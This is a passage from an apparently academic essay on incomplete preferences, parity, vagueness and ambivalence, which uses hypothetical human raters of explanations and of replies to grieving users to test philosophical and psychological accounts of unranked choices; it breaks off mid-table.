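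A failed two-sided test rules out only the simplest version of near-equal value, in which the rater detects a given difference equally well whichever options she is comparing. To go further, a researcher needs to know how hard each comparison is, or needs a different kind of answer from the rater, such as that she wants to put off the choice.

### How someone without a ranking still chooses

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that a person who is undecided between two options still has to take one in a forced choice, and that someone with complete preferences could have taken the same one. So a single forced choice can't reveal that a person has no ranking of the two options.

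The explanation rater's preferences still limit what she chooses, though. Economists commonly assume that a person with incomplete preferences chooses an option only if she prefers no other available option to it. Offered x, x+ and y together, the rater would never take x, because she prefers x+ to it, but she could take either x+ or y. Van Hees and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to resist the conclusion that small-improvement cases make rational choice impossible. Even if she finds no option at least as good as all the others, some options remain that she has no reason to reject in favour of another.

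Her preferences don't determine which of these she takes. She might pick arbitrarily, as if by tossing a coin, and reverse about half of her choices when she sees the pair again. Or she might have a default, such as taking whichever answer appears on the left. If the company shuffles the positions, its records will show an even split between x and y even if she always follows this default.

Habit has the opposite effect. If she remembers picking the vivid explanation last time and sees no reason to change, she may pick it on all ten occasions and look as though she strictly prefers it. Consistent choices therefore don't prove that a person has a ranking. In Karni and Vierø's model, an investor with more incomplete preferences keeps her holdings through larger price changes, but her holdings are also harder to predict because a wider range of them is consistent with her preferences.

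The explanation rater might also settle on a weight for vividness each time she chooses, perhaps wanting something vivid because the last article she read was dull. Suppose this weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, so that she picks x over y half the time. If the editor raises the vividness mark from 6 to 6.5, she picks the vivid explanation about 65% of the time. At 7 she picks it about 78% of the time, and at 8 or above practically always. We would also expect a gradual rise like this if the two explanations were nearly equal in value, so the rise alone can't show that a rater had a complete ranking of the original pair.

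## Incommensurable, on a par, vague or unknown: four accounts of an unranked pair

The explanation rater's preferences don't rank her two explanations, but we can't infer from this how good the explanations are. One might be better even though she can't see it. Or neither might be better, and another rater might still firmly prefer one, just as someone can be set on a career in music without thinking it a better career than law.

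Philosophers have argued mostly about the value of the options. They start from pairs like the explanation rater's, where neither option seems better and a small improvement to one doesn't make it seem better. Joseph Raz thought some of these pairs can't be ranked in value. Ruth Chang thinks the options in many of them are "on a par", which she distinguishes from being better, worse or equally good. John Broome thinks it is indeterminate which option is better. On the epistemic account, either one option is better or the two are equally good, and we don't know which.

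Any such comparison has to be in some respect. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) points out that Mozart can be better than Michelangelo only in some way, such as at chess or in creativity. The rigorous explanation may be clearly better for a medical student before an exam even if neither explanation is better overall. "Overall" can stand for a list of everything that matters, so using the word doesn't assume a formula for combining the items.

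In matters of taste, the value of the options nearly matches the person's preferences, since a tea that tastes better to someone is more or less one that she likes better. Value and preference can differ for explanations, because an explanation can inform people well or badly whatever the rater thinks of it.

### Raz on options with no ranking

Vividness and rigour are incommensurable if they lack a common measure, such as a rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. But Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used the word for many loosely related ideas. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, he used "incomparable" to mean the same thing.

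Options can be ranked even if the values involved have no common measure. We can see that Mozart was more creative than a hopeless sculptor without a common scale for music and sculpture. Options might also lack a ranking when only one value is involved. If pleasure is the only value, as John Stuart Mill arguably thought, but pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, two pleasures might still have no ranking.

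Raz's best-known example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still wouldn't be better than the musical one. The example applies the small-improvement argument to value.

Raz also argued from cases where comparing would itself be a mistake. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thought this was because regarding companionship and money as incommensurable is part of being capable of companionship. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than any sum of money, because it implies that anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he didn't think they would be. In his view, someone who sees companionship and money differently has chosen another kind of life, which may be fulfilling in other ways. Chang objects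 that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

Even if Raz is right about marriage, his argument doesn't apply to the explanation rater. Weighing vividness against rigour betrays neither, and the company is paying her to do it. The case that her explanations have no ranking in value rests on the small-improvement argument.

Raz didn't think that a missing ranking makes choice irrational. If there are good reasons for each option, they justify choosing either.

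### Chang's chain of sculptors

Chang accepts that sometimes neither option is better and the two aren't equally good, but she doesn't think it follows that they are incomparable. She thinks most philosophers have overlooked a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good, which is that the options are on a par. Someone who had never thought of equality might make a similar mistake, concluding that two things are incomparable whenever neither is better.

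Her argument uses an imaginary and very bad sculptor called Talentlessi:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they aren't equally creative.
2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.
3. A chain of sculptors links Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs slightly from the next in a single respect relevant to creativity.
4. For two very different artists, a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable.
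5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.

If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but none of the usual three relations holds, some other relation must hold, and Chang calls it parity.

Step 4 is the controversial step, and the explanation rater's marks show how it could fail. She gave the vivid explanation 6 for vividness and 2 for rigour, gave the rigorous one 2 and 6, and thought that vividness should count for between 40% and 60%. Suppose an editor makes the vivid explanation steadily duller. When its vividness mark is 4.6, the rigorous explanation has the higher total at every weight in her range. At 4.7, the vivid one has the higher total if vividness counts for 60% (3.62 to 3.60) but not if it counts for 40%, so the two are unranked. If being unranked means being incomparable, then a tenth of a mark can determine whether the two explanations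 are comparable, and step 4 is false if such a small change can do that.

Chang anticipates cases somewhat like this. Suppose we can't compare one person's well-being with another's, and we call a state of affairs better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second pair makes it (10, 10), which is better than the first. Chang restricts step 4 to cases where we can balance one consideration against another, which this rule doesn't do. It is less clear whether the restriction excludes the explanation rater, who does balance vividness against rigour but has a range of weights instead of a single one. A supporter of Chang could also say that the two explanations are on a par once the mark reaches 4.7. The arithmetic is the same on either description, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

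Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain works like the old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain. If "comparable" is vague like "heap", each step along the chain can seem safe even though the whole chain isn't. Chang replies that vague words usually apply in degrees, while two things are either comparable or not. She isn't sure that this reply is decisive, and Elson argues that it fails. The explanation rater's case gives Elson some support. The rater may be quite unsure whether 61% is an acceptable weight for vividness. If so, there is no definite mark at which her ranking disappears, and step 4 would seem true wherever we looked.

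### Rabinowicz on permissible preferences

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity by the preferences a person may rationally have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his analysis holds that one option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either one.

There are four possible attitudes to a pair of items: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, and having no ranking. Each may or may not be rationally permissible, but at least one must be, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. Parity covers the four relations in which both preferences are permissible, whether or not indifference or having no ranking is also permissible. Rabinowicz accepts that some of the 15 may be only logical possibilities.

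On this analysis, two options can be on a par even if a rater has a complete and perfectly stable ranking of them. She may always prefer the vivid explanation while a colleague always prefers the rigorous one, without either being mistaken. But their opposite preferences do not prove that the explanations are on a par, since one of the raters might have a preference that rationality forbids.

Rabinowicz's analysis uses a set of rankings, each of which a person could reasonably adopt. It resembles the theory in which a set of utility functions must agree, but the functions in that theory together describe one person's incomplete preferences.

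One might object that preferring the vivid explanation involves believing it is better, and that this belief is false if the two explanations are on a par. It would be strange for rationality to permit a preference that depends on a false belief. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value relations revisited*, concedes that his 2008 model is vulnerable to several objections and argues that a different interpretation of preference avoids them. Johan Gustafsson objects that if Chang's argument for a fourth value relation works, a similar argument should also give us a fourth preference relation. The rater could then regard two explanations as on a par in her own preferences, which the four attitudes don't allow for.

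### Broome's collapsing principle

Suppose Herbert is a borderline case of baldness. Counting his hairs wouldn't tell us whether he is bald, because "bald" has no exact boundary. Broome's "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) treats "better than" in the same way. There may be no determinate fact about whether one of two explanations is better or they are equally good.

Many philosophers accept that "better" is sometimes vague. Raz did, and he thought that some options were incomparable as well. Broome argued that the two can't coexist, using what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", it runs as follows:

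*If it is false that y is better than x, and it is not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.*

The thought is that x then has an advantage that y lacks, and any advantage, however slight, is enough to make it better.

Suppose the rigorous explanation y stays fixed while the vivid one, x, gradually improves. Suppose also that they start out incomparable, so it is false that either is better. After enough improvements x is plainly better, but because "better" is vague, there is an earlier stretch where it is neither true nor false that x is better. Throughout that stretch it remains false that y is better, because x has only improved. By the collapsing principle, it is then true that x is better, which is a contradiction. So if they started out incomparable, there would have to be an exact point at which x became better. Broome rejected incomparability rather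 than accept such a point. If it is indeterminate from the start whether x is better and whether y is better, neither claim is false, and the collapsing principle doesn't apply.

In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson replies that the principle produces a contradiction from any borderline case. For example, a contest might give an explanation one point if it is short and none if it isn't, and one entry might be borderline short. It is false that a 900-page textbook, which scores nothing, scores more than this entry, but not false that the entry scores more than the textbook. By the collapsing principle, the entry scores more, so it is short. But the same reasoning shows that the entry scores less than a single sentence, which scores one point, so it isn't short.

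A defender could restrict the principle to comparatives like "heavier" and "better", and exclude contests with a cut-off. But this assumes that "better" is the right kind of comparative, which is close to the argument's intended conclusion. The vagueness account doesn't depend on the principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues without it that vagueness can explain most of what puzzles people about such pairs.

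Chang has a different objection to the vagueness account. If Jack has to sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, as "bald" or "not bald", and nothing is at stake, he could reasonably toss a coin. If Jill sorts Herbert the other way, she and Jack have no real disagreement. But Chang thinks a coin toss would be out of place if Jack had to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and that if Jill gave the opposite answer, they would have something to argue about. They might disagree about how much each aspect of creativity matters, but she thinks that would be a real disagreement too.

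She seems right about how most people would react. But people who believed there was an unknown answer would also object to settling it by tossing a coin. The example counts against treating Mozart and Michelangelo like Herbert, but it doesn't favour parity over ignorance.

### An answer that nobody knows

The epistemic account resembles the suggestion that the explanation rater slightly prefers one option without noticing. But in the epistemic account the unknown difference can be large, so someone who can't decide between law and music may be about to make a serious mistake.

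Ignorance explains why a small improvement might not change her judgement. Suppose the rater thinks x is equally likely to be three marks better or three marks worse than y. A new image adds half a mark to x. It is now either 3.5 marks better or 2.5 marks worse, so she still doesn't know which explanation is better. Her choices are harder to explain, because the average difference has risen from zero to half a mark. If she goes by averages, she should now pick x every time. To explain why she doesn't, the epistemic account has to add something, such as that she has no definite probabilities to average with.

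In Chang's first reply, you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. You have special authority about how things taste to you, so it would be odd to insist that one really tastes better but you can't tell. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that your memory of the coffee might have faded by the time you drank the tea. Chang answers that we could instead compare two dresses, which you can see side by side.

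The reply is persuasive about taste, but a rater has no such authority over which of two explanations informs people better. For cases like that, Chang describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She says the members have positive evidence for this conclusion and haven't merely failed to find a winner. The committee is wrong if one philosopher has shown more talent. But Chang thinks careful people often reach such conclusions, so anyone who says the conclusions are generally mistaken ought to explain why. Still, it can be hard for people to tell whether they have found that neither option is better or have failed to find out which one is.

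Chang has another argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. Suppose a legal career is clearly worse than a career in philosophy, and its salary rises in small steps until it is clearly better. She assumes that, with careers so different, one dollar can't turn the worse one into the better one. So at some salary the legal career must be neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

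On the epistemic account, some particular dollar does make the difference, but we don't know which one. That sounds odd, but perhaps only because we could never identify the dollar.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, defend the completeness of value from the logic of language. They argue that every comparative expression obeys the following principle, where F can be "good", "tall" or any similar word:

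*If two things are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of the two is at least as F as the other.*

The opening condition excludes things to which the word doesn't apply. For example, the number four isn't as tasty as itself, because "tasty" doesn't apply to numbers. Dorr and his co-authors argue that we need the principle to explain why certain inferences are plainly valid, and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences. They add elsewhere that linguists who study comparatives widely assume it, though many philosophers reject it.

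Some of their arguments also use Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. Suppose the standard for a good explanation falls between x and its improved version x+, so that x+ is good and x isn't. If the other explanation, y, is good, it is better than x, and if y isn't good, x+ is better than y. Either way, x, x+ and y can't be related as the small-improvement argument requires.

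*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable options. The principle is open to doubt. If an explanation can count as good by being either vivid or rigorous enough, one explanation might be barely vivid enough while another is not quite rigorous enough, and it isn't obvious that the first is better overall.

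Even if Dorr and his co-authors are right, their conclusion doesn't settle whether Broome's account or the epistemic one is correct, since both allow that one explanation is at least as good as the other. It also doesn't establish that the rater has a preference, because she may not have ranked the two explanations even if they can be ranked in value.

### What the rater would do on each account

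An account of value predicts choices only if we also assume something about how the person responds to value. Suppose the rater knows everything relevant about both explanations, apart from any hidden fact about which is better, and correctly understands her situation.

If the explanations are incomparable in value, on a par or vaguely related, she may pick either each time she sees them, and an even split over ten occasions would be unsurprising. A small improvement to one needn't change this. Chang sees an important difference between parity and incomparability, because she thinks a choice is justified only if the options are comparable. This difference affects how we should judge the rater's choice, but gives us no reason to expect a different one.

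She might also choose consistently. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby create a reason to stick with it. Broome gives a related reason for sticking with a career. Someone who chooses law over music has also rejected any worse career in music, and can take one later only by disowning the earlier decision. People benefit from this sort of commitment in their careers but mostly not when rating explanations, so we might expect their career choices to be more consistent even if both pairs were on a par.

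On the vagueness account, the rater could settle the matter by stipulating, for example, that vividness counts for exactly half. A small improvement would then decide her choice. Chang would say that this answers a different question from which explanation is better overall. But Chang also says that it is often rational to switch to a new standard when the old one makes choosing difficult, so a rater who found two explanations on a par might set a weight in the same way.

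Thinking longer should help most on the epistemic account, where a ranking exists but is unknown. If careful raters can work out the ranking, they should come to agree with each other and with their own earlier choices. On the other accounts, reflection may only confirm that there is no determinate ranking. Yet people may also become consistent because they have committed themselves to an option. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants made more consistent choices from round to round, but they may have been either discovering a ranking or creating one.

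New information about the options is a poor way to tell the accounts apart, because it could change the rater's preference under any of them. If a trial showed that readers remember twice as much of the vivid explanation a week later, she would learn that it was better than she thought. She could then reasonably prefer it, whether she had previously not known how the two explanations ranked or they had been on a par as far as she knew.

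The accounts can have the same implications even for gambles. The philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) considered a choice between two gambles like these. The first gives the improved vivid explanation on heads and the improved rigorous one on tails. The second gives the original rigorous explanation on heads and the original vivid one on tails. Hare argued for the first because it guarantees an improved explanation. But whichever way the coin lands, the explanation it gives isn't better than the one the second gamble would have given.

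On the explanation rater's marks, though, the first gamble averages 4.25 and the second 4.0 at every weight from 40% to 60%. Someone who thinks all those weights are acceptable should take the first gamble, and so should someone who thinks one of them is correct but doesn't know which.

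## Ambivalence: conflicting values held at once

The explanation rater can be fairly relaxed about having no ranking, because she would be content to see either explanation published. The grief rater thinks that misleading a bereaved user and hurting one would both be seriously wrong.

Psychologists mostly study ambivalence towards a single thing. The grief rater may be ambivalent about the frank reply alone, because he admires its honesty and dislikes its bluntness. He also holds values that favour different replies. These two kinds of conflict often occur together, but each can occur without the other. If he had to choose between two copies of the frank reply, one with a typing error, he would have strong mixed feelings about both but no trouble choosing. A mother choosing between hearing her son sing and visiting an old friend might see nothing bad in either plan and still be badly torn.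 Only a conflict between the options gives someone a reason to choose A one day and B the next.

### Measuring mixed evaluations

A single scale from "very bad" to "very good" can't measure ambivalence, because a torn person and an uninterested one may both answer in the middle. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet's attitude to suicide, where a neutral or slightly positive answer would hide nearly everything of interest about his state of mind.

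Researchers therefore ask for two ratings. A participant first rates how favourable her favourable thoughts are, ignoring the rest, and then does the same for her unfavourable thoughts. If *P* and *N* are the two strengths, the score that Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed in 1995 is

$$\text{ambivalence}=\frac{P+N}{2}-|P-N|.$$

The first term is the average strength of the two evaluations, and the second is a penalty for being one-sided.

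| Favourable (P) | Unfavourable (N) | Net evaluation (P − N) | Ambivalence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

The people in the first and third rows both have a net evaluation of zero, but the first barely cares and the third has strong feelings both ways. The people in the second and fourth rows both get a score of 2, though one is evenly balanced and the other leans towards approval, so we couldn't use the score to predict how consistently they would choose.

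The formula is partly a convention. If *S* is the stronger rating and *W* the weaker, it simplifies to (3*W* − *S*)/2, so the weaker rating counts three times as much as the stronger, but the idea of ambivalence doesn't require that ratio. The score Kaplan proposed in 1972 is twice the weaker rating. It treats the first and last rows as equally ambivalent, while the 1995 score puts them two points apart.

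*Ambivalence versus Valence* raises a problem with such scores when most people like the thing they are rating. If everyone's favourable rating is higher than their unfavourable one, the 1995 score reduces to (3*N* − *P*)/2, and a high score may mainly reflect a low opinion of the thing. A researcher could then attribute an effect of dislike to ambivalence. To avoid this, the paper estimates the effects of the favourable and unfavourable ratings separately, using data from 286 American and 126 Chinese participants.

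These scores measure whether a person holds conflicting evaluations. To find out whether she feels torn, researchers usually ask her. *Ambivalence about Social Welfare* criticises both approaches, calling the first "operative" and the second "meta-attitudinal". They can produce different results for the same person. The grief rater might value honesty and kindness equally strongly but seldom feel conflicted, because she seldom thinks about both at once. People can also feel torn when their evaluations hardly conflict. Psychologists have found that people feel more conflicted the further their attitude is from the one they would like to have, even after controlling for how mixed their evaluations are. For example, someone might enjoy meat but wish she didn't.

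People also have social reasons to report mixed feelings. On a controversial topic, seeing both sides can make a person look thoughtful and is less likely to offend anyone. A rater whose employer wants careful judgements might say he was torn when he had simply picked the reply he liked. The two-rating method is less open to this, but it relies on people's ability to set aside half of what they think while they rate the other half.

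### Why a torn person changes his answer

Ambivalence doesn't explain inconsistent choice by itself, because something also has to vary between occasions. If the grief rater cared strongly about both values and always gave them the same weights, he would make the same choice every time, unless the two balanced exactly.

Political scientists found that people often gave a different answer when an interviewer came back with the same survey question. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain these changes without assuming that people have changed their minds. They suggest that most people hold considerations on both sides of most political issues. A question brings only some of these to mind, and those a person has thought about recently are more likely to come up. She then answers by roughly averaging them.

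The grief rater could be choosing in the same way. On Monday, having just read about a hospital that concealed its mistakes, he thinks of several reasons for honesty and picks the frank reply. On Thursday, after going to a funeral, he picks the consoling one. He still cares about honesty and kindness as much as before, but he weighs them differently when he decides.

Suppose three considerations come to mind each time, drawn at random from a large store, and he goes with the majority. If half of the store favours honesty, he picks the frank reply half the time. If two thirds of it does, he picks the frank reply about 74% of the time, and his answers on two occasions differ about 38% of the time. If he thinks harder and 25 considerations come to mind, he picks the frank reply about 96% of the time when two thirds of the store favours honesty, but still only half the time when the store is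 evenly split. Thinking harder makes him more consistent only if his considerations lean one way overall.

Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, reports experimental evidence that attention can change people's choices while their values stay fixed. He assigned values to the options' attributes, so he knew how much each should matter to participants. They reacted much more to some attributes than to others. When he told them the value of a desirable attribute, they paid far more attention to it, even if they already knew the value and could see that he had chosen at random what to tell them. This supports one step of Zaller and Feldman's account, though these participants had no deep values at stake.

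The evidence from surveys is weaker. If people answer from whatever is on their minds, rewording a question to bring up particular considerations should change their answers. In Zaller's *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990), this changed the pattern of support in two of the four policy areas tested. Zaller later accepted that his model leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape.

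It is also unclear how often ambivalent people change their answers. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol describe mixed earlier evidence on whether ambivalence makes opinions less stable, and suggest that the effect depends on how certain people are of their opinions. The grief rater might be sure that both values matter but unsure which reply to pick, so a researcher would need to ask what he is certain of.

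Mixed evaluations of a single option can also make a person's judgements less reliable. *Attribute Conflict and Preference Uncertainty* found in experiments that people judged an option more slowly and with more error when its attributes were further apart, for example when it was very good in one way and poor in another. But they judged faster and with less error when the attributes were extreme. The attributes of a very honest and very unkind reply are both far apart and extreme, so it isn't obvious whether a rater would judge it more or less reliably than one that is middling on both.

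### What happens when more is at stake

Suppose the frank reply leads by *k* on honesty, and the consoling reply leads by *k* on kindness. If the rater puts a weight of *w* on honesty and 1 − *w* on kindness, the frank reply's overall lead is

$$wk-(1-w)k=(2w-1)k.$$

This is positive when *w* is above one half and negative when *w* is below, whatever the size of *k*. If *w* is equally likely to fall on either side of one half, he picks the frank reply 50% of the time.

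So we can raise the stakes without changing his choices. Suppose *k* is 1 when a user asks whether her new haircut was a mistake, and 5 when a user asks whether his father might have lived. If *k* is the strength of the case on each side, the 1995 formula gives him an ambivalence score of 1 for the haircut and 5 for the death, even though he splits evenly in both cases.

When his weights lean one way, raising the stakes might help to distinguish shifting weights from a small difference in value that he can't reliably detect. Suppose *w* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65. It is above 0.5 three quarters of the time, so he picks the frank reply 75% of the time whether *k* is 1 or 30. For a rater whose *w* is always 0.55 but who makes Bradley–Terry errors, the frank reply leads by 0.1 when *k* is 1 and by 3 when *k* is 30. She picks it about 52% of the time in the first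 case and 95% in the second.

In practice, it would be hard to raise the stakes equally on both sides. People may also think longer when more is at stake, which could make the ambivalent rater more consistent too. Higher stakes could instead leave someone with no ranking at all. In Hill's theory in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), a person's preferences are indeterminate when she isn't confident enough in the relevant beliefs for the stakes involved. She might be able to rank two investments when she has £10 to spend, but not when she has her life savings.

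### Ambivalence or uncertainty about abortion

R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm looked for ambivalence in the answers Americans gave about when abortion should be legal. Their 1995 study covered seven situations, ranging from a danger to the woman's health to any reason at all. They expected the least predictable answers from people with conflicting core values, such as those who believe both that a fetus's life is sacred and that a woman should decide for herself. Their model gives the probability that someone answers "yes" as

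$$P(\text{yes})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here μ is how strongly a person's religion, education and other characteristics incline her to "yes", and σ is how much her answers vary around that inclination. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the ratio μ/σ into a probability. If μ is 1, she answers "yes" 84% of the time when σ is 1 and 69% of the time when σ is 2.

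Answers could also be unpredictable because people know too little. Alvarez and Brehm separated this explanation from ambivalence by looking at the effect of information. Someone who is unsure what a policy would do should become more predictable as she learns about it, so σ should shrink. Information should not make someone torn between two values more predictable, and it might even increase σ by giving her more to say on each side. They concluded that Americans were ambivalent about abortion and not merely uncertain. In *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997), they used similar methods and concluded instead that opinions on racial policy varied because people were uncertain.

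A recent analysis applies the model to Argentina, which legalised abortion on request in 2020. In a 2022 online survey by the University of San Andrés, 1,021 people considered seven similar situations. They also said how far they agreed that life begins at conception and that women have the right to decide over their own bodies. About 23% strongly agreed with both statements. People who agreed more strongly with both gave more variable answers about abortion on three grounds: any reason, poverty, and a woman with a partner wanting no more children.

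Alvarez and Brehm expected better-informed people to give more variable answers, but these people tended to give less variable ones. By itself, this result would suggest uncertainty rather than ambivalence. Both may have contributed to the variability, with information helping people who were unsure but not those whose values conflicted. Testing this would require estimating the effect of information separately for people with and without conflicting values.

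A larger difficulty in using these surveys to explain inconsistent choice is that the model estimates how well a person's characteristics predict a single answer, and nobody in the Argentine survey answered the same questions again. Suppose 100 people strongly agree with both statements, and 50 of them say "yes" to abortion for any reason. All 100 might be wavering, or 50 might always say "yes" and 50 always "no" because of experiences the survey didn't ask about. The model would estimate the same unpredictability in both cases, but only in the first would anyone be choosing inconsistently.

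The ratio μ/σ is also ambiguous. A person with μ of 1 and σ of 2 has the same 69% chance of saying "yes" as a person with μ of 0.5 and σ of 1. The researchers can tell a weaker inclination from a more variable one only by making assumptions about how people's characteristics affect μ and σ.

### Torn but decided, undecided but calm

A person can feel torn between two options and still rank them firmly. A colleague of the grief rater might care about honesty and kindness as strongly as he does, but think that honesty comes first when someone asks a direct question. She would pick the frank reply on all ten occasions and hate doing it, and a slightly gentler version of the consoling reply wouldn't change her mind. Her preferences over these replies are complete and stable, even though she is as ambivalent as he is.

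A third rater might find that honesty and kindness balance exactly, and so judge the two replies equally good. He is then indifferent between them, though not in the everyday sense of not caring. Because he is indifferent, a small improvement to either reply, such as one gentler phrase, would make him prefer that reply.

Alvarez and Brehm's 1997 article describes ambivalence as coming from "incommensurable choices". That may often be true, because conflicts between values are harder to settle when the values have no common measure. But people can also be ambivalent when the values do have a common measure. Suppose a man selling his late mother's house would accept £400,000 but not a pound less. He can put an exact price on keeping it, but he may still be miserable when he signs the contract.

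A missing ranking doesn't imply ambivalence either. Suppose we divide all the explanation rater's marks for vividness and rigour by 100. The vivid explanation still scores higher overall when vividness counts for 60% and lower when it counts for 40%, so she still has no ranking. But the two explanations now differ very little on either value, so she would have little reason to feel torn. Similarly, the person with the two investments may care about nothing but money and lack a ranking only because she doesn't trust her estimates of the returns.

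Conflict between values may make people more likely to say that they can't compare two options. In *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences*, Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues (2012) varied the size of the trade-off between two options. For example, one flat might be slightly cheaper and the other slightly closer to work, or one might be far cheaper and the other far closer. When the differences were large, participants who could call the options incomparable did so more often, and those who could only state a preference or indifference were more likely to say they were indifferent.

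*Analyse expérimentale du comportement décisionnel* (Deparis, Mousseau and Oztürk, 2010) describes the group's earlier plan for varying conflict without making either option better overall. Students about to look for housing would first compare many flats, described by rent and closeness to places that mattered to them. The researchers would use these answers to draw curves through flats that a student found equally attractive. Any two flats on the same curve should be equally good for that student, but the conflict between rent and location increases the farther apart they are on the curve. In the second stage, half of the students would be able to answer "incomparable".

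This design depends on finding flats that are equally attractive, which is difficult. In *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences*, people adjusted one option until it was as good as another, then adjusted the second to match the first. The two results should have agreed, but they differed in a consistent direction. If a similar bias affects the curves, one of two supposedly equal flats could be better than the other.

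A wide difference in rent and location is also only an indirect sign of ambivalence. A student can see that one flat is much cheaper and the other much closer without feeling strongly about either. Large trade-offs may be less familiar than small ones, and the 2010 plan lists lack of experience among the reasons people might call options incomparable. *Choice under Conflict* reports other experiments in which people were more likely to put off a choice when it involved more conflict, but that could also have several causes.

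The 2012 result is more useful as a warning about the word "indifferent". Students gave that answer more often when two equally attractive flats differed more, which mere indifference doesn't obviously explain. It is more likely that some students found the choice hard and had no other way to say that neither flat was better. The grief rater might do the same with his pair.

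## What repeated choices alone can reveal

Suppose the company asks its three raters to judge their pairs a thousand times instead of ten, and each picks A 500 times. The company can be more confident that each rater's true rate is close to 50%, but it still can't tell why.

An uneven choice rate also has several possible explanations. If someone picks A over B 70% of the time, she may be indifferent between them, or have no ranking of them, and habitually pick A in such cases. Her values may instead favour A seven times in ten, or she may be choosing as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with a score gap of about 0.85 in A's favour. No amount of data on how often she picks A over B can separate these explanations, so researchers need other evidence, such as her choices among other options, the order in which her reversals occur, or the time she takes to choose.

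### Comparing both options with a third

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief among economists that a person's choices must reveal complete preferences. Their criterion for indifference is equivalent to Karni and Vierø's definition, under which a person is indifferent between two options only if both compare the same way with every other option. If she has no ranking of x and y, a third option may be worse than y but not worse than x.

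A blog post, *A Madness to Her Method* (2010), retells their example. Mrs Watson has to choose one of three things, x, y or z, for her two children to share. One child ranks them y, z, x, and the other ranks them x, y, z. She always chooses y over z, because both children prefer it. The children disagree about x and y, and about x and z, so she tosses a coin in those cases. If she were indifferent between x and y, she would prefer x to z, because she prefers y to z. She doesn't, so by the criterion, x and y are incomparable for her.

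The post objects that a series of coin tosses could lead Mrs Watson to swap y for x and then x for z, which both children like less than y. She can avoid this, as the explanation rater can, by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. The post also rightly objects that Eliaz and Ok can find indecision only where choices have this odd structure. For example, the explanation rater's two explanations score (6, 2) and (2, 6) for vividness and rigour. Suppose the only other explanations available score (1, 1) and (9, 9). Both of her explanations are better than the first of these and worse than the second, so the criterion would count her as indifferent between her two.

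To find the gap in her ranking, the company needs a third explanation that closely resembles one of the first two. For example, it could cut a useful qualification from the rigorous explanation, which might reduce its marks to (2, 5.5). The original rigorous explanation scores higher than the cut version at every weight she accepts, but the vivid explanation scores higher than the cut version at only some of those weights.

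*Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that if some incomplete ranking explains a person's choices, so does one that satisfies the criterion. The criterion is therefore a rule for deciding which unranked pairs to call indifferent, and her choices can't prove it wrong.

### From choices to choice probabilities

Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the criterion to people who choose inconsistently. They look at which options a person sometimes chooses from each menu and ignore how often. Indifference can explain her choices if there is a complete ranking, with ties allowed, in which the options she sometimes chooses from each menu are exactly the best ones on it. A lack of strict preference can explain them if there is a ranking, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, in which those options are exactly the ones ranked below nothing else on the menu.

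Both explanations require that if she sometimes chooses an option from a menu, she also sometimes chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. Each explanation then needs one more condition, which concerns when an option x must be among her choices from a larger menu:

- **Indifference:** she must sometimes choose x if, in a choice between two, she sometimes picks it over *at least one* of the options she sometimes chooses from the menu.
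- **Lack of strict preference:** she must sometimes choose x if, in such choices, she sometimes picks it over *every* option she sometimes chooses from the menu.

The condition for indifference is stricter because, in a complete ranking, any option that ties with one of the best is also one of the best. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that whenever a person's choices satisfy both the shared requirement and the relevant condition, a ranking of the corresponding kind exists.

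Their main example has three options:

| Options offered | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| x and y | Each half of the time |
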